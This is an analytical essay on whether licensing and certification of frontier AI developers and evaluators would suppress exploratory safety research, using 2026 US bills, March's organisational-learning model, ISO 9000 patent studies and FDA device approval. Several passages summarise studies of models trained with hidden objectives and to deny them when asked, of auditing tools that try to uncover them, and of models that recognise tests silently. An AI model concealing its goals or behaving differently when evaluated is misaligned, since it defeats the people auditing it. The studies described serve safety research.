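# Do licensing and certification of frontier AI developers and evaluators suppress exploratory safety research?

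## What is being licensed, and what safety research needs

Licensing and certification control who may do risky work and on what terms. Aviation, medicine and banking have long used them. In 2026 members of the US Congress proposed similar rules for companies that build frontier models (general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time) and for organisations that test those models. One worry is that such rules would suppress exploratory safety research, the search for unknown failures of AI systems or for new ways to detect and prevent them. Studies of firms that adopted ISO 9000, the international quality-management standard, partly support this worry.

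A safety team wants to train a small language model to deceive its users, to find out whether a detection method would catch it. An evaluator, an outside organisation that tests new models for dangerous abilities, wants to replace its standard test with an untried one. In the United States, at the end of 2026, neither appears to need a government's permission. Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, describes federal safeguards as largely voluntary and the mandatory proposals in Congress as not yet law. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, and similar duties take effect in New York in January 2027. Several of the pending proposals could change whether permission is needed, though few could do so for both decisions.

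### Five kinds of control, and what they attach to

A licence is government permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful, such as driving. Registration only requires people or organisations to put their name and specified details on an official list, usually without a judgement of quality. For example, the owner of a new café in England must register it with the local council, which cannot refuse. Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that an organisation, process or product meets a standard, like the organic label on a box of eggs. Accreditation is formal recognition that a tester, auditor or certifier is competent to do its work, and the body that inspects the egg farm needs it. Under approval regulation, nobody may sell or release a product until a regulator has judged the evidence on it, as with new prescription medicines.

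These terms are also used more loosely than defined here. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses "approval regulation" to include permission to develop and produce a product as well as to market it. In that wider sense, approval regulation would apply to laboratory work. The paper also cites the US Federal Aviation Administration, whose "type certification" approves an aircraft's design and whose "production certification" allows a manufacturer to build copies. Both are government permissions, although they are called certifications.

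What the control applies to matters at least as much as the kind of control. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), an early and detailed discussion of AI licensing, notes that a government could license either the entity or the activity, and could require the license for deployment or as early as training. The 2026 proposals also cover individual products and evaluators.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has outlined, but not introduced as a bill, a charter system that would license AI companies. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), a company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its right to operate, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority. New York requires companies only to register. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual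 revenue must enter their details on a state portal by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, would apply to the product rather than the company. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime in which a developer needs approval before it can release an advanced model.

Licences for an activity are less common in AI proposals but have clearer precedents in other fields. Anderljung and colleagues cite two. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before they fly and then operate under restrictions. Under the US Federal Select Agent Program, most people who possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register, follow handling rules and submit to inspection. The AI counterpart would be a licence to train a frontier model.

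The FRONTIER Act would direct a federal official to license and oversee independent verification organisations, private bodies that evaluate how AI developers manage risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). A draft bill from the AI company Anthropic would instead have evaluators register with the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

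The table applies these objects to the two decisions. Its entries are inferences from the outlines of the proposals.

| Object of control | Example | Team that trains a small deceptive model | Evaluator that changes its test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Jayapal's charter framework | Needs no permit for the experiment, but its employer needs a charter and could lose it | Free to change, unless the evaluator itself counts as an AI company |
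| Product | MONITOR Act | Free to proceed while the model stays in the laboratory | Free to change, but the regulator may not accept the result as evidence |
| Activity | A licence to train, as Anderljung and colleagues discuss | Needs permission before training, if the rule reaches small models | Free to change, unless the test involves a restricted activity |
| Evaluator | FRONTIER Act; Anthropic's draft | Free to proceed | Needs permission if the conditions of the licence or registration name a method |

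Much depends on the size of the model being studied. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill on emergency shutdowns, would cover only systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train, and it excludes incidents that occur within red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) or other structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Most research models would fall far below that threshold. But it would not exempt a developer's own team that wanted to make a frontier model deceptive to see whether findings from small models hold at full scale. The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues call the strongest of the current bills, would have government evaluators test models before internal as well as external deployment. A model trained to deceive would presumably fail, so the bill's effect on this research would depend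 on whether laboratory use counts as internal deployment.

### Which safety work is exploration

Organisation theorists, following James March, distinguish exploration from exploitation. Exploration is the search for new methods or knowledge, with uncertain and often distant returns. Exploitation is the refinement and reuse of methods and knowledge that an organisation already has. The term is not a criticism, since an evaluator needs to run the same test on every new model to compare one with the next. In AI safety, exploitation includes repeated standard tests and compliance reports. Exploration includes training deliberately flawed research models, much of interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), open-ended searches for failures, and inventing tests.

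Researchers call the flawed models "model organisms", by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) summarises an early example from 2025, in which researchers gave one language model a hidden objective and compared eight auditing techniques in a blind game. Because a test on one model shows little about auditing in general, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret loyalty to one country. They trained some on sample conversations that show the behaviour and others on invented documents that describe it. They then trained all 56 further not to disclose the behaviour when asked directly.

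An automated investigator, itself a language model, examined each of the 56 models with different tools and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, succeeding if any was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings of raw text for the model under test to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for examining the model's internal activity did less well. Sparse autoencoders, which break that activity into separately readable features, gave little benefit on any type of model, and one method that adjusts the activity towards honesty cut success to 22.3%. Rankings also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, so tools that helped on easy models often hurt on hard ones.

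One comparison in AuditBench helps show how standard tests differ from open search. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the investigator results from Petri, an auditing program that expands written instructions into long test conversations, using a stock set of instructions. Overall success fell slightly, to 30.9%, but the effect varied by behaviour. The investigator identified the models that defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without Petri, while its success on a behaviour concerning animal welfare dropped from 60 runs to 37. The stock instructions, which were mostly about high-stakes sabotage, helped the investigator detect some things it missed with free questioning, but it also missed some that free questioning had revealed. An auditor would want both methods, and a rule that supported only the stock set would lose what only free questioning reveals.

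By October, there was reason to doubt the models used in this kind of experiment. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reports on 80 published research models, each with a hidden decision rule, that were retrained by another method. The originals had kept only 85.7% of the parent model's score for chat quality and 46.7% of its score for natural-looking reasoning; retraining recovered much of the loss. Retraining also improved the results of the logit lens, an interpretability tool that reads a model's half-formed predictions from its middle layers, most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In a separate set of 19 models, the tool's performance rose with general knowledge, at a correlation of 0.76. The models and sets were small, and Wang and colleagues did not retest AuditBench, where the logit lens had done poorly. Still, an evaluator who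 fixed its choice of tools on the evidence of February 2026 would have had reason to reconsider that choice eight months later. New behaviours to test for also keep appearing. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) concerns models that recognise a test without saying so, which would weaken any standard test whose result depends on the model behaving normally.

The boundary between the two kinds of work moves over time. Petri, for example, began as a new method and is becoming routine. Anderljung and colleagues want evaluations to become more standardised, more automatic and less dependent on the evaluator's judgement, but in the same work they call eliciting a new model's abilities something of an "art" that needs creativity and experience. These views are compatible, because a field that never made its discoveries routine would waste them. The difficulty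 for a regulator is timing, since it can require standardisation before anyone knows which method deserves it.

### How a regime could reduce exploration

Five channels could carry the effect that critics fear: cost, delay, fixed methods, fewer entrants and fear of sanction.

Compliance takes money and, probably more important, the time of people who could otherwise be looking for new failures. Anderljung and colleagues, who think licensing may become warranted for the most dangerous models, acknowledge that regulation could burden research on reliability and safety and so worsen the problem it is meant to solve. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that firms do too little safety research even without regulation, because it has large upfront fixed costs and much of its benefit spills over to competitors.

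Delay does the most harm to research that relies on trial and error. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of their models only for testing versions of their tools, because full runs for every design decision would have been impractical. Having a regulator review each version would more or less stop such a programme, while a single approval at the start would slow it a little.

Even a cheap, quick regime can require the wrong test. Anderljung and colleagues warn that premature government action risks "ossification". If a rule in early 2026 had required auditors to use sparse autoencoders, it would have bound them to a tool that gave AuditBench's investigator almost no benefit. A rule that specifies no method can still reward paperwork. Trout notes that critics of insurers as private regulators cite cases in which insurers encouraged clients to avoid liability through box-checking.

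The cost of a licence burdens small organisations most, so regulation can strengthen incumbents. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies in response. Research could also suffer. Wang and colleagues are three people at a university, and AuditBench's first authors were on a fellowship programme. If evaluators needed a licence, researchers like these could still publish, but a developer would have less reason to engage them if their tests did not count towards its legal duties.

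Fear of sanctions can deter research even when no regulator has refused permission or imposed a fine. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that leading laboratories already avoid deep safety work with competitors because they fear legal, financial and reputational exposure. Their uncertainty is about competition law, so the paper supports the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect would be under a licence. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) is closer to the case of the deceptive model. The European Union's AI law exempts research from some or all of the duties on commercial use, but the paper argues that publishing a model may void the exemptions and bring the full duties and liability into force. If so, a team that released its flawed models for others to study, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, could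 be taking a legal risk by following good scientific practice. This is a legal argument about what could happen, and it isn't based on a count of abandoned projects.

### How a regime could increase exploration

The channels in the other direction are demand for better evidence, access to models, funding and trust.

A regulator who must decide whether a model is safe needs conclusive tests, which hardly exist for hidden behaviours. The best tool in AuditBench still failed in more than four runs out of ten, on models far simpler than those at the current frontier. A regulator who refused weak evidence would create a market for better methods, but one who accepted any completed test would create a market for cheap tests. Disclosure rules also create demand for evidence, though less strongly. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, describes an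 "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave society exposed. It presents California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as an attempt to escape this dilemma by making companies produce evidence about their own risks.

Access may be the strongest inducement for outside researchers. Tools that look inside a model need its internal data, and the university and fellowship teams above worked on published models. A licence could include the right to examine unpublished ones. A lighter route is a "safe harbor", which protects outside testers from legal action. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends one for AI evaluators, similar to those for cybersecurity testing, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). The two routes differ in whom they admit. A licence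 that gives a few evaluators deep access can shut out everyone else, in which case it increases exploration by providing access but reduces it by limiting who can take part.

Regulation can also come with funding for safety research. Trout records that advocates of insurance as regulation cite insurers who paid for such research. New York has launched a university centre to evaluate advanced AI systems, with $55 million in donations and capital according to The Paypers. The centre will also help review the safety frameworks that companies submit. How much exploratory research it does will depend on how its staff divide their time between reviewing frameworks and designing new tests.

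Trust is the most speculative of the nine. The trade publication CIO Dive reports that third-party auditing could help build trust in AI among the businesses that use it, but that is trust in the product, and exploratory research depends on trust in the evaluator. A developer that trusts an outside team may give it a model early and allow tests the developer has not seen in advance. Officials who have accredited an evaluator may accept its findings from an unfamiliar method, or they may trust only the method they examined for accreditation.

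## ISO 9000 certification in the photography and paint industries

The worry that certification discourages exploration owes much to research on ISO 9000, which the International Organization for Standardization introduced in 1987. To be certified, a firm writes down its procedures, and an outside registrar checks that it follows them. Mary Benner and Michael Tushman, two management scholars, compared the certificates of photography and paint companies with their patents over twenty years. More certification was associated with more inventions that reused what a firm already knew. An older model of how people in an organisation learn from its rules, and how the rules improve, may help explain why.

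### Why fast conformity limits what an organisation learns

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) simulates an organisation whose members hold beliefs about a world they cannot observe directly. The world consists of 30 yes-or-no questions, and a coin toss settles the true answer to each. Each of the 50 members starts with a randomly assigned yes, no or no opinion on every question. The organisation also has a "code", the official beliefs that a real firm would keep in its procedures, norms and rules. The code starts with no opinion on any question.

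In each round, if the code contains an opinion that a member doesn't share, the member adopts it with probability p1, which March calls the socialisation rate. When p1 is 0.9, almost everyone conforms at once, while at 0.1 a disagreement lasts ten rounds on average.

The code can also change in each round, to follow the members who are right on more questions than it is. If most of these members disagree with the code on a question, it may switch to their answer. The chance that it stays the same is (1 − p2)^k, where p2 sets how readily the code changes and k is the number of these members who disagree with it minus the number who agree. If p2 is 0.5 and k is 3, the code has a one-in-eight chance of staying the same.

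Nobody in the model tests a belief. Knowledge improves only because the code is revised to match the beliefs of people who are right more often, including their mistaken beliefs, and everyone else learns from the code. Eventually all 50 members and the code agree on every question. If the world stays the same and nobody leaves, their beliefs then stop changing, even where they are all wrong.

March ran 80 simulations at each setting. Organisations whose members conformed slowly to the code ended up knowing more than those whose members conformed fast, and they did best when the code itself changed fast. Conforming helps a member in the short run, because the code is right more often than the average member. But the code can improve only if somebody disagrees with it. Suppose the code is wrong on one question and ten members are right. If each member has a 0.9 chance per round of adopting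 the code's belief (p1), on average nine of the ten will adopt the error after one round. If the chance is 0.1, about six will still hold the right answer after five rounds, so the code has much longer to learn it from them.

Not everyone has to be slow. March also tried organisations with a mixture of fast learners (0.9) and slow ones (0.1), and the mixed group ended up knowing more than a uniform group with the same average learning rate. Before everyone agreed, most of the improvement came from the slow learners, but the fast learners got most of the benefit. Since nobody gains by being slow while others are fast, an organisation that leaves the choice to individuals may well have too few slow learners.

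New recruits can do the same job. They know less on average than the people they replace, but some of what they know is missing from the code, so moderate turnover improves the code when members conform quickly. Turnover matters most when the world changes. March let each true answer flip with a probability of 2% per round, or about three flips every five rounds across the 30 questions. Without turnover, the code's accuracy rose and then fell to chance, because everyone had come to agree and there was no source of new answers. When newcomers replaced a tenth of the members each round, accuracy stayed at a moderate level. March adds that turnover helps less if the organisation recruits people who already agree with its code.

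The model shows how conformity could reduce learning, but its numbers don't predict what would happen in any real firm. It also assumes that the code follows people who really are better informed, and in a new field it can take years to find out who they were.

### How a certificate could change what a firm works on

An ISO 9000 certificate should act somewhat like a higher p1, since the firm has to write its code down and an outsider checks that people follow it. Benner and Tushman's explanation also covers which projects a firm chooses. *Reflections on the 2013 Decade Award* (2015) describes the usual steps of process management. A firm maps its processes for buying, product development or manufacturing, removes wasted steps and then keeps to the streamlined version. This is meant to reduce variation in how people work, but it also means the firm comes across fewer accidental improvements.

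The firm also begins to judge its work by what it can easily measure, such as efficiency and the satisfaction of existing customers. Improvements to current products do well on both measures. A new technology has no production costs to reduce and no customers to survey, so it tends to lose when managers compare projects. Benner, who then taught at Wharton, told the school's publication Knowledge at Wharton that concentrating on measurable processes may crowd out this kind of innovation.

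This might do little harm in a factory, but after process management succeeded in manufacturing, it spread to earlier stages of the business, including the design of new products. Benner gives the example of a company that has applied for patents only on its big ideas. It decides to improve its patenting process and measures success by the number of applications. It may well get more patents, each less important, and its figures will show an improvement.

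March's paper also helps explain why a firm might not notice the problem and correct it. Exploitation produces results sooner than exploration, and practice makes a firm better at what it already does. A firm can become so good at an inferior method that a better one looks worse when the firm first tries it.

Benner and Tushman (2003), in *Exploitation, exploration, and process management*, argue that process management helps organisations in stable conditions but is incompatible with anything beyond incremental innovation. Industries often move towards efficiency as their technology matures, and it is sensible for a firm to move with them. Benner and Tushman warn that programmes like ISO 9000 push every firm towards efficiency, whatever stage its industry has reached.

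### Twenty years of patents

Benner and Tushman tested the argument in *Process management and technological innovation* (2002), using data on the photography and paint industries from 1980 to 1999. They chose industries that faced different conditions. Photography was moving from chemical film to digital technology, so its firms had a strong reason to explore. Paint makers were mostly trying to cut costs and reduce the solvents in their products. ISO 9000 didn't exist until 1987, so the first seven years of data show what the firms did before any could be certified.

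Benner and Tushman measured process management by counting each firm's ISO 9000 certificates. They measured exploration by how far each firm's patents built on knowledge it had used in earlier patents. The most exploratory patents were based entirely on knowledge new to the firm, while the least exploratory relied almost completely on knowledge it had used before.

A fall in exploration can mean two things in data like these. The table shows two possible outcomes of certification for a hypothetical firm that previously had 100 patents a year, 40 of which used new knowledge.

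| Invented firm | All patents | Using new knowledge | Reusing the firm's knowledge | Share using new knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before certification | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| After: refinement grows | 160 | 40 | 120 | 25% |
| After: exploration shrinks | 100 | 25 | 75 | 25% |

The exploratory share falls to 25% in both outcomes. In the first, the firm explores as much as before and does much more refinement, while in the second it makes 15 fewer exploratory inventions a year. An AI laboratory that hired fifteen compliance staff to work beside its ten safety researchers would be like the first firm. Exploration would be a smaller share of its work, but it would make no fewer discoveries.

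In both industries, more extensive certification was associated with more patents that built on existing knowledge, and with a larger share of such patents in the total. Both increases could occur whether or not exploratory innovation fell. But in photography, the number of patents based entirely on new knowledge also fell significantly, as the last row of the table shows. The effect in paint was weaker, according to Knowledge at Wharton. *Perspectives on the productivity dilemma* (Adler, Benner and colleagues, 2009) reports a fall in exploratory innovation only for photography. Benner and Tushman's best-known conclusion, that exploitation crowds out exploration, is therefore well supported for photography but goes somewhat further than the paint results.

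Photography firms also lost some less adventurous work. Patents became rarer when up to nearly 40% of the knowledge they drew on was already the firm's, and more common when 80% or more was. This may be the more worrying result for AI safety, where much exploratory work adapts known methods to a new problem. A rule that protected only the most novel ideas would not cover such work. Most of the auditing tools that Sheshadri and colleagues compared in AuditBench adapted known methods in this way.

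### The switch to digital photography

A firm might explore less in its patents yet still bring out new technology on time. Benner looked at products in *Dynamic or static capabilities?* (2009), which follows the photography industry over a decade as digital technology replaced silver-halide chemistry, the basis of film. She studied how firms responded, through new products, to each new generation of digital technology. She used panel models, which follow the same firms from year to year, and hazard models, which estimate how likely an event is at each point in time if it hasn't yet happened.

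Firms with more process management responded less to the new technology. The effect was stronger for incumbents already established in film than for firms that entered photography from elsewhere. This fits the explanation that closely following documented routines makes it harder to change technology, since incumbents had more film routines to preserve.

In the 2002 paper, Benner and Tushman speculated that Kodak's and Polaroid's slow response to digital photography may have come partly from their efforts to exploit what they knew about film. The 2009 results make this more plausible, although certificates and digital cameras spread through the industry during the same years. Comparing firms with each other helps to separate the two trends, but it can't rule out that the firms most committed to film were also the most eager to get certified.

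### Did certification cause the change?

Firms chose whether to seek ISO 9000, so cause and effect are hard to separate. Managers who had already decided to get as much as possible out of film might have welcomed a programme for improving efficiency, in which case the certificate would be a result of that decision. Research on why firms certify weakens this objection a little. Anderson and colleagues found in 1999 that American firms with higher exports to Europe were more likely to seek the certificate, and Corbett found in 2004 that exports drove early certifications. If a firm certified because a European customer demanded it, the firm's interest in research had less to do with the choice. But exporters may differ from other firms in ways that also affect their research.

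Random assignment would answer the objection better, and one study apparently had it. In their part of *Perspectives on the productivity dilemma*, Tushman and Benner describe a 2008 natural experiment by Tilcsik in which chance determined which industrial engineers received ISO 9000 training. The trained engineers became more efficient and less creative. The difference was greater on more uncertain tasks and lasted for three years. Tilcsik attributed it to weaker intrinsic motivation and a narrower way of thinking about problems. This is useful evidence, but it concerns the training of individuals. A firm might make up for the lost creativity by hiring or by giving exploratory work to others.

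Another problem with using patents is that firms keep some inventions secret and never patent others, so a change in patenting may partly be a change in what they choose to patent. The company in Benner's example that starts counting its applications could begin filing for small improvements it used to ignore, which would lower the share of its patents that are exploratory. That can't easily explain the photography result, since extra small patents wouldn't reduce the number of exploratory ones. The measure is also relative to the firm, so a paint company that patents something in a field new to it counts as exploring, even if other companies have known the field for decades.

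Studies of business performance have more mixed results than the patent research. Terziovski and colleagues found no link between ISO 9000 and organisational performance among Australian firms in 1997, nor did Singels and colleagues among Dutch firms in 2001. Basque companies surveyed by Casadesús and colleagues in the same year reported substantial operational and financial benefits. These surveys don't contradict Benner and Tushman, who expected efficiency to improve. A firm that became more efficient but explored less could show no change in that year's results, and the harm from exploring less might appear only when the technology changed.

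In their 2015 article, Benner and Tushman recount another explanation, given by researchers who had expected benefits and found none. Early adopters take up a programme because it solves a problem they have, and they adapt it to their needs. Later adopters give in to pressure and take a standard version that is less useful to them. If this is right, licensing might produce results like those of the late adopters, because a legal requirement puts every firm under pressure at once, including those that would never have volunteered.

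Several of Benner and Tushman's co-authors in *Perspectives on the productivity dilemma* doubt that routine and exploration are always in conflict. Sidney Winter, an economist who helped develop the theory of organisational routines, compares such routines to personal skills. A skilled performer does most things without deliberate thought, which leaves attention free to decide what to do next and how to improve on the last attempt. Winter suggests that systematic innovation can make routine and exploration support each other. He also recognises the risk of "doing the wrong thing well", which means using a practised response in a situation that doesn't suit it.

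According to the introduction to the same article, a firm can explore at one level while relying on settled routines below it, or keep to a fixed sequence of tasks while experimenting within each step. Similarly, in AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues could compare new auditing tools because the investigator's task stayed the same.

Other contributors look at who designs the rules and why. Paul Adler distinguishes bureaucracy that helps people coordinate from bureaucracy meant to extract profit from their work, and he expects the second kind to hinder exploration. John Paul MacDuffie, and separately Emi Osono and Hirotaka Takeuchi, use Toyota as an example of a company that combines efficiency with continual change. Toyota shows that the combination is possible, but it is one unusually successful company, and so is weak evidence of what happens to an average firm that seeks a certificate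 because its customers want one.

The evidence that ISO 9000 reduced exploration in photography is fairly good, but it is weaker support for the claim that certification generally does so. Benner and Tushman also discuss two companies that used Six Sigma, a related programme for reducing defects. Motorola invented it and later lost its lead in mobile phones, and 3M's chief executive blamed it for damaging the company's creativity. They acknowledge that these anecdotes can't establish a cause, and Motorola also had to compete with the iPhone.

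### Separate units for exploration

Benner and Tushman recommend that firms keep process management but separate it from exploratory work, in what they call an ambidextrous organisation. One unit improves the existing business and keeps variation low, while another experiments, with its own managers, culture, measures of success and incentives. The two have only a few deliberate links, and senior managers decide which experiments to develop further. They give the example of USA Today, where weekly editorial meetings were the only connection between the newspaper and its online business. The website could use the newspaper's journalism without adopting its way of working.

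The evidence for ambidexterity is encouraging, but it doesn't show that separate units are the best way to achieve it. Raisch, Birkinshaw and colleagues (2009), in *Organizational Ambidexterity*, report that large studies generally find better performance in firms that both explore and exploit. This is only an association, and successful firms can more easily afford to do both. Of the three studies they cite for it, one, by Gibson and Birkinshaw, concerns business units whose employees divide their time between the two kinds of work. Another, by Lubatkin and colleagues, stresses how closely senior managers work together. Adler and colleagues had earlier described production workers who moved between routine work and quality circles, small groups that meet to solve problems.

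A separate exploratory unit may discover something that the rest of the company never uses, so its managers need links to the main business. But adding links makes it easier for the main business's habits to spread into the unit. Raisch and colleagues conclude that firms need both separation and integration, in proportions that depend on the task and change over time. Nespresso remained fully autonomous within Nestlé for more than two decades. Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto also stayed separate for decades, but its links with other parts of the company grew.

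A separate unit can also lose its purpose, because it has to spend more time on efficient operations as its products succeed and competitors arrive. A simulation by Siggelkow and Levinthal favoured temporary separation, in which a firm sets up independent units to explore and later reintegrates them. An exemption that a regulator grants to a named research unit could therefore easily outlast the unit's research.

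By 2015 Benner and Tushman were less sure of their remedy, separate units. Cheap communication and modular products had moved much innovation out of firms and into open communities of volunteers and outside specialists. Benner and Tushman thought separate units might still suit traditional innovation inside a firm, but they didn't know what structure would suit a firm that also depended on open communities.

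### What carries over to an AI laboratory

AI safety looks more like photography than paint. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that AI evaluators may have to rethink their tools within months, whereas paint makers could refine their products for years with little risk that the refinements would become useless. The relevant version of March's model is therefore the one with a changing world, in which complete agreement eventually does the most damage.

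Whether the mechanism applies depends on what a regime examines. ISO 9000 affected firms through their everyday routines. A rule that required a laboratory to document all its safety work, and had an auditor check that its researchers followed the documents, would closely resemble ISO 9000. Approval of finished models would resemble it less, since it would not regulate the laboratory's methods. Pressure on open-ended research would then come through the budget, if managers moved people from that research to the tests that approval required.

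The measures also differ. Photography firms were judged on cost and customer satisfaction, and neither measure inherently favours new technology. A safety regulator could ask for evidence of something closer to exploration, such as a laboratory's search for failures outside its standard tests. This would be difficult to do well. The number of new failures found is easy to count, but a laboratory could raise it by reporting trivial ones, much like the firm that filed more and smaller patents.

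A second model in March's paper, of competition between organisations whose results vary, helps show where consistency is worth having. Variability is an advantage when many organisations compete to be best, because it makes an exceptional result more likely, but a disadvantage when the aim is to avoid being worst. Releasing an AI model is closer to trying to avoid being worst, since one bad release could do more harm than several careful ones prevent. Finding a way to detect deception is closer to competing to be best, since most attempts can fail without much loss if one works and others can use it. This is a reason to certify the procedure for releasing models and to leave the search for new methods as free as possible, with several independent teams rather than one coordinated programme.

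Keeping the two apart may be harder in an AI laboratory than it was at USA Today. Safety researchers often need the company's newest model, its computing power and the engineers who built it, all of which belong to the part of the company that a licence would control most closely. A separate unit that could study only small, old models would be free to explore but might miss the failures that matter most. A unit with full access would probably have to follow the same security rules as everyone else, though a regulator could write those rules without prescribing the unit's research methods.

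Benner found that process management in photography slowed incumbents more than firms that came from outside the industry. If the same is true of AI safety, small teams and newcomers would be best able to keep exploring under certification. The further risk is that they might not be able to get certified, which would leave the work to the established laboratories, where certification is likely to reduce exploration most.

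## Government approval of medical devices

The maker of a new heart implant cannot sell it in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has judged the evidence for it, whereas ISO 9000 certification was voluntary and photography firms could sell cameras without it. The MONITOR Act would put developers of advanced AI models in a position similar to the implant maker's. The economists Ariel Dora Stern and Parker Rogers have measured how device approval affects inventors, and both found that it holds some of them back. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies the FDA, argues that approval also makes firms run experiments they would otherwise skip.

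### What a device must show before sale

The FDA sorts devices into about 1,700 generic types and assigns each type to one of three classes by risk, according to the FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device*. Makers of Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, generally only have to register their facility and follow basic rules. Makers of Class II devices usually have to show that their device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, a procedure known as 510(k). Class III is for devices that sustain life, go inside the body or could pose an unreasonable risk. These devices need premarket approval, the FDA's most stringent requirement according to its *How to Study and Market Your Device*. Their makers must supply valid scientific evidence that gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, which generally requires clinical trials.

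*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey in which 204 mostly early-stage firms estimated the average cost of FDA requirements at $24 million for a Class II device and $75 million for a Class III device. *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices* (Rising and Moscovitch, 2015) covers 27 devices that the FDA approved after priority review between 2006 and 2013. Their main trials took a median of three years, and the longest took about seven.

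A markedly new kind of device starts in Class III, the most strictly regulated class, because nobody knows its risks. Since 1997 its maker has been able to request a lower class by showing that lighter controls are enough, but without a request the device stays in Class III.

To collect evidence from patients, makers must first give them an unapproved device, which the investigational device exemption allows. For a study that poses a significant risk, the sponsor sends its plan to the FDA and to an institutional review board, a committee that protects research subjects. The study may start once the board has approved it and 30 days have passed since the FDA received the plan, unless the agency objects. A study with less risk needs only the board's approval to start. In general, participants must give informed consent, and the sponsor must monitor the study and may not market the device. Testing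 on a laboratory bench or on animals doesn't need an exemption.

### Why the first device of a kind waits longest

Stern (2016), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, compared approval times for the first high-risk device of each kind with those for later ones. Review took 7.2 months (34%) longer for the first device, which implies roughly 28 months rather than 21. Stern estimated that such a delay cost more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a new device to market. An earlier version of the study, in Stern's (2014) *Essays in the Economics of Health Care and the Regulation of Medical Technology*, used approvals from 1977 to 2007 and estimated that the delay equalled 16% to 21% of the time a pioneer could expect to have the market to itself.

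New drugs show the opposite pattern, though a much weaker one. Carpenter and colleagues found in 2010 that the second drug to enter a market waited about a week longer for approval than the first. Stern explained in a discussion on IGERT Video Hall that approval lengthens the first drug maker's effective monopoly but shortens the first device maker's, so a very novel device brings less of an advantage.

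Stern's evidence suggests that the FDA takes longer over a first device because nobody has settled what the application should contain, rather than because the FDA doesn't understand the technology. Stern compared approval times using the FDA's product codes, the labels under which it groups similar devices. The FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, which uses electrical pulses to correct dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984. From 1997 it gave some later models new codes because their design had changed, for example to place two electrodes in the heart instead of one. By then the FDA knew the technology well, yet the first device under each new code still took longer. Once Stern accounted for new codes, whether the technology itself was new did not help explain approval times. Later approvals also became faster when the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device.

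This suggests that much of the delay came from the lack of an agreed form of evidence. An AI evaluator with an untried test could face the same problem, even if the regulator's scientists understood the test.

Stern also found that small firms were less likely to be first in a new device market. This could be because delay costs more for a firm with little money, but small firms may have other reasons to avoid going first, such as the cost of teaching doctors to use an unfamiliar product.

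The comparison of codes isn't a true experiment, because the FDA creates a new code when a design has changed, and a redesigned defibrillator may raise safety questions that the original did not. Similarly, the FDA probably publishes guidelines when it has learned enough about a device type to write them, so approvals might have become faster even without them. The study also covers only devices that won approval, so it measures how much longer pioneers waited but not how many inventions firms abandoned because they expected to wait.

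### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules

Rogers measured how inventors responded when the FDA moved a device type to a lower class. He studied 12 types that went from Class III to Class II, including soft contact lenses for daily wear, and 56 that went from Class II to Class I, including ventilator tubing.

Rogers used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in device types that stayed in their class from the change in those that moved. If patents on a reclassified type rose from 8 to 24 a year while those on similar types rose from 8 to 12, the estimated effect would be 16 minus 4, or 12 patents a year. He used three comparison groups: types with similar figures beforehand, types that treat similar conditions at similar risk, and types that the FDA moved only later.

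The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. It would fail if, for example, the FDA moved a device type to a lower class because it expected a wave of inventions. Rogers gives reasons to doubt that this happened. The FDA took nearly a decade to reclassify contact lenses, and manufacturers describe its timing as unpredictable. The moves to Class I mostly followed acts of Congress and relied on past counts of injuries and deaths. He also found no sign that the groups were diverging in the ten years before a reclassification. The table gives his main results.

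| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | At least 140% more | 62% more, but not statistically significant in his preferred comparison |
| New firms | 600% more, in FDA submissions | 72% more, in patent filings |
| Prices of procedures using the device | No clear change | 32% lower |
| Serious harm to patients | No consistent change, with a possible rise in hospitalisations | 61% to 71% fewer hospitalisations |

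The 600% increase was from one new firm per device type per decade to about seven. Firms with the least FDA experience increased their submissions by about 850%, and the most experienced by about 50%. Submissions jumped at once, partly because firms already had products they had not thought worth the cost of approval. Patents rose gradually, which suggests that the change also led to new research.

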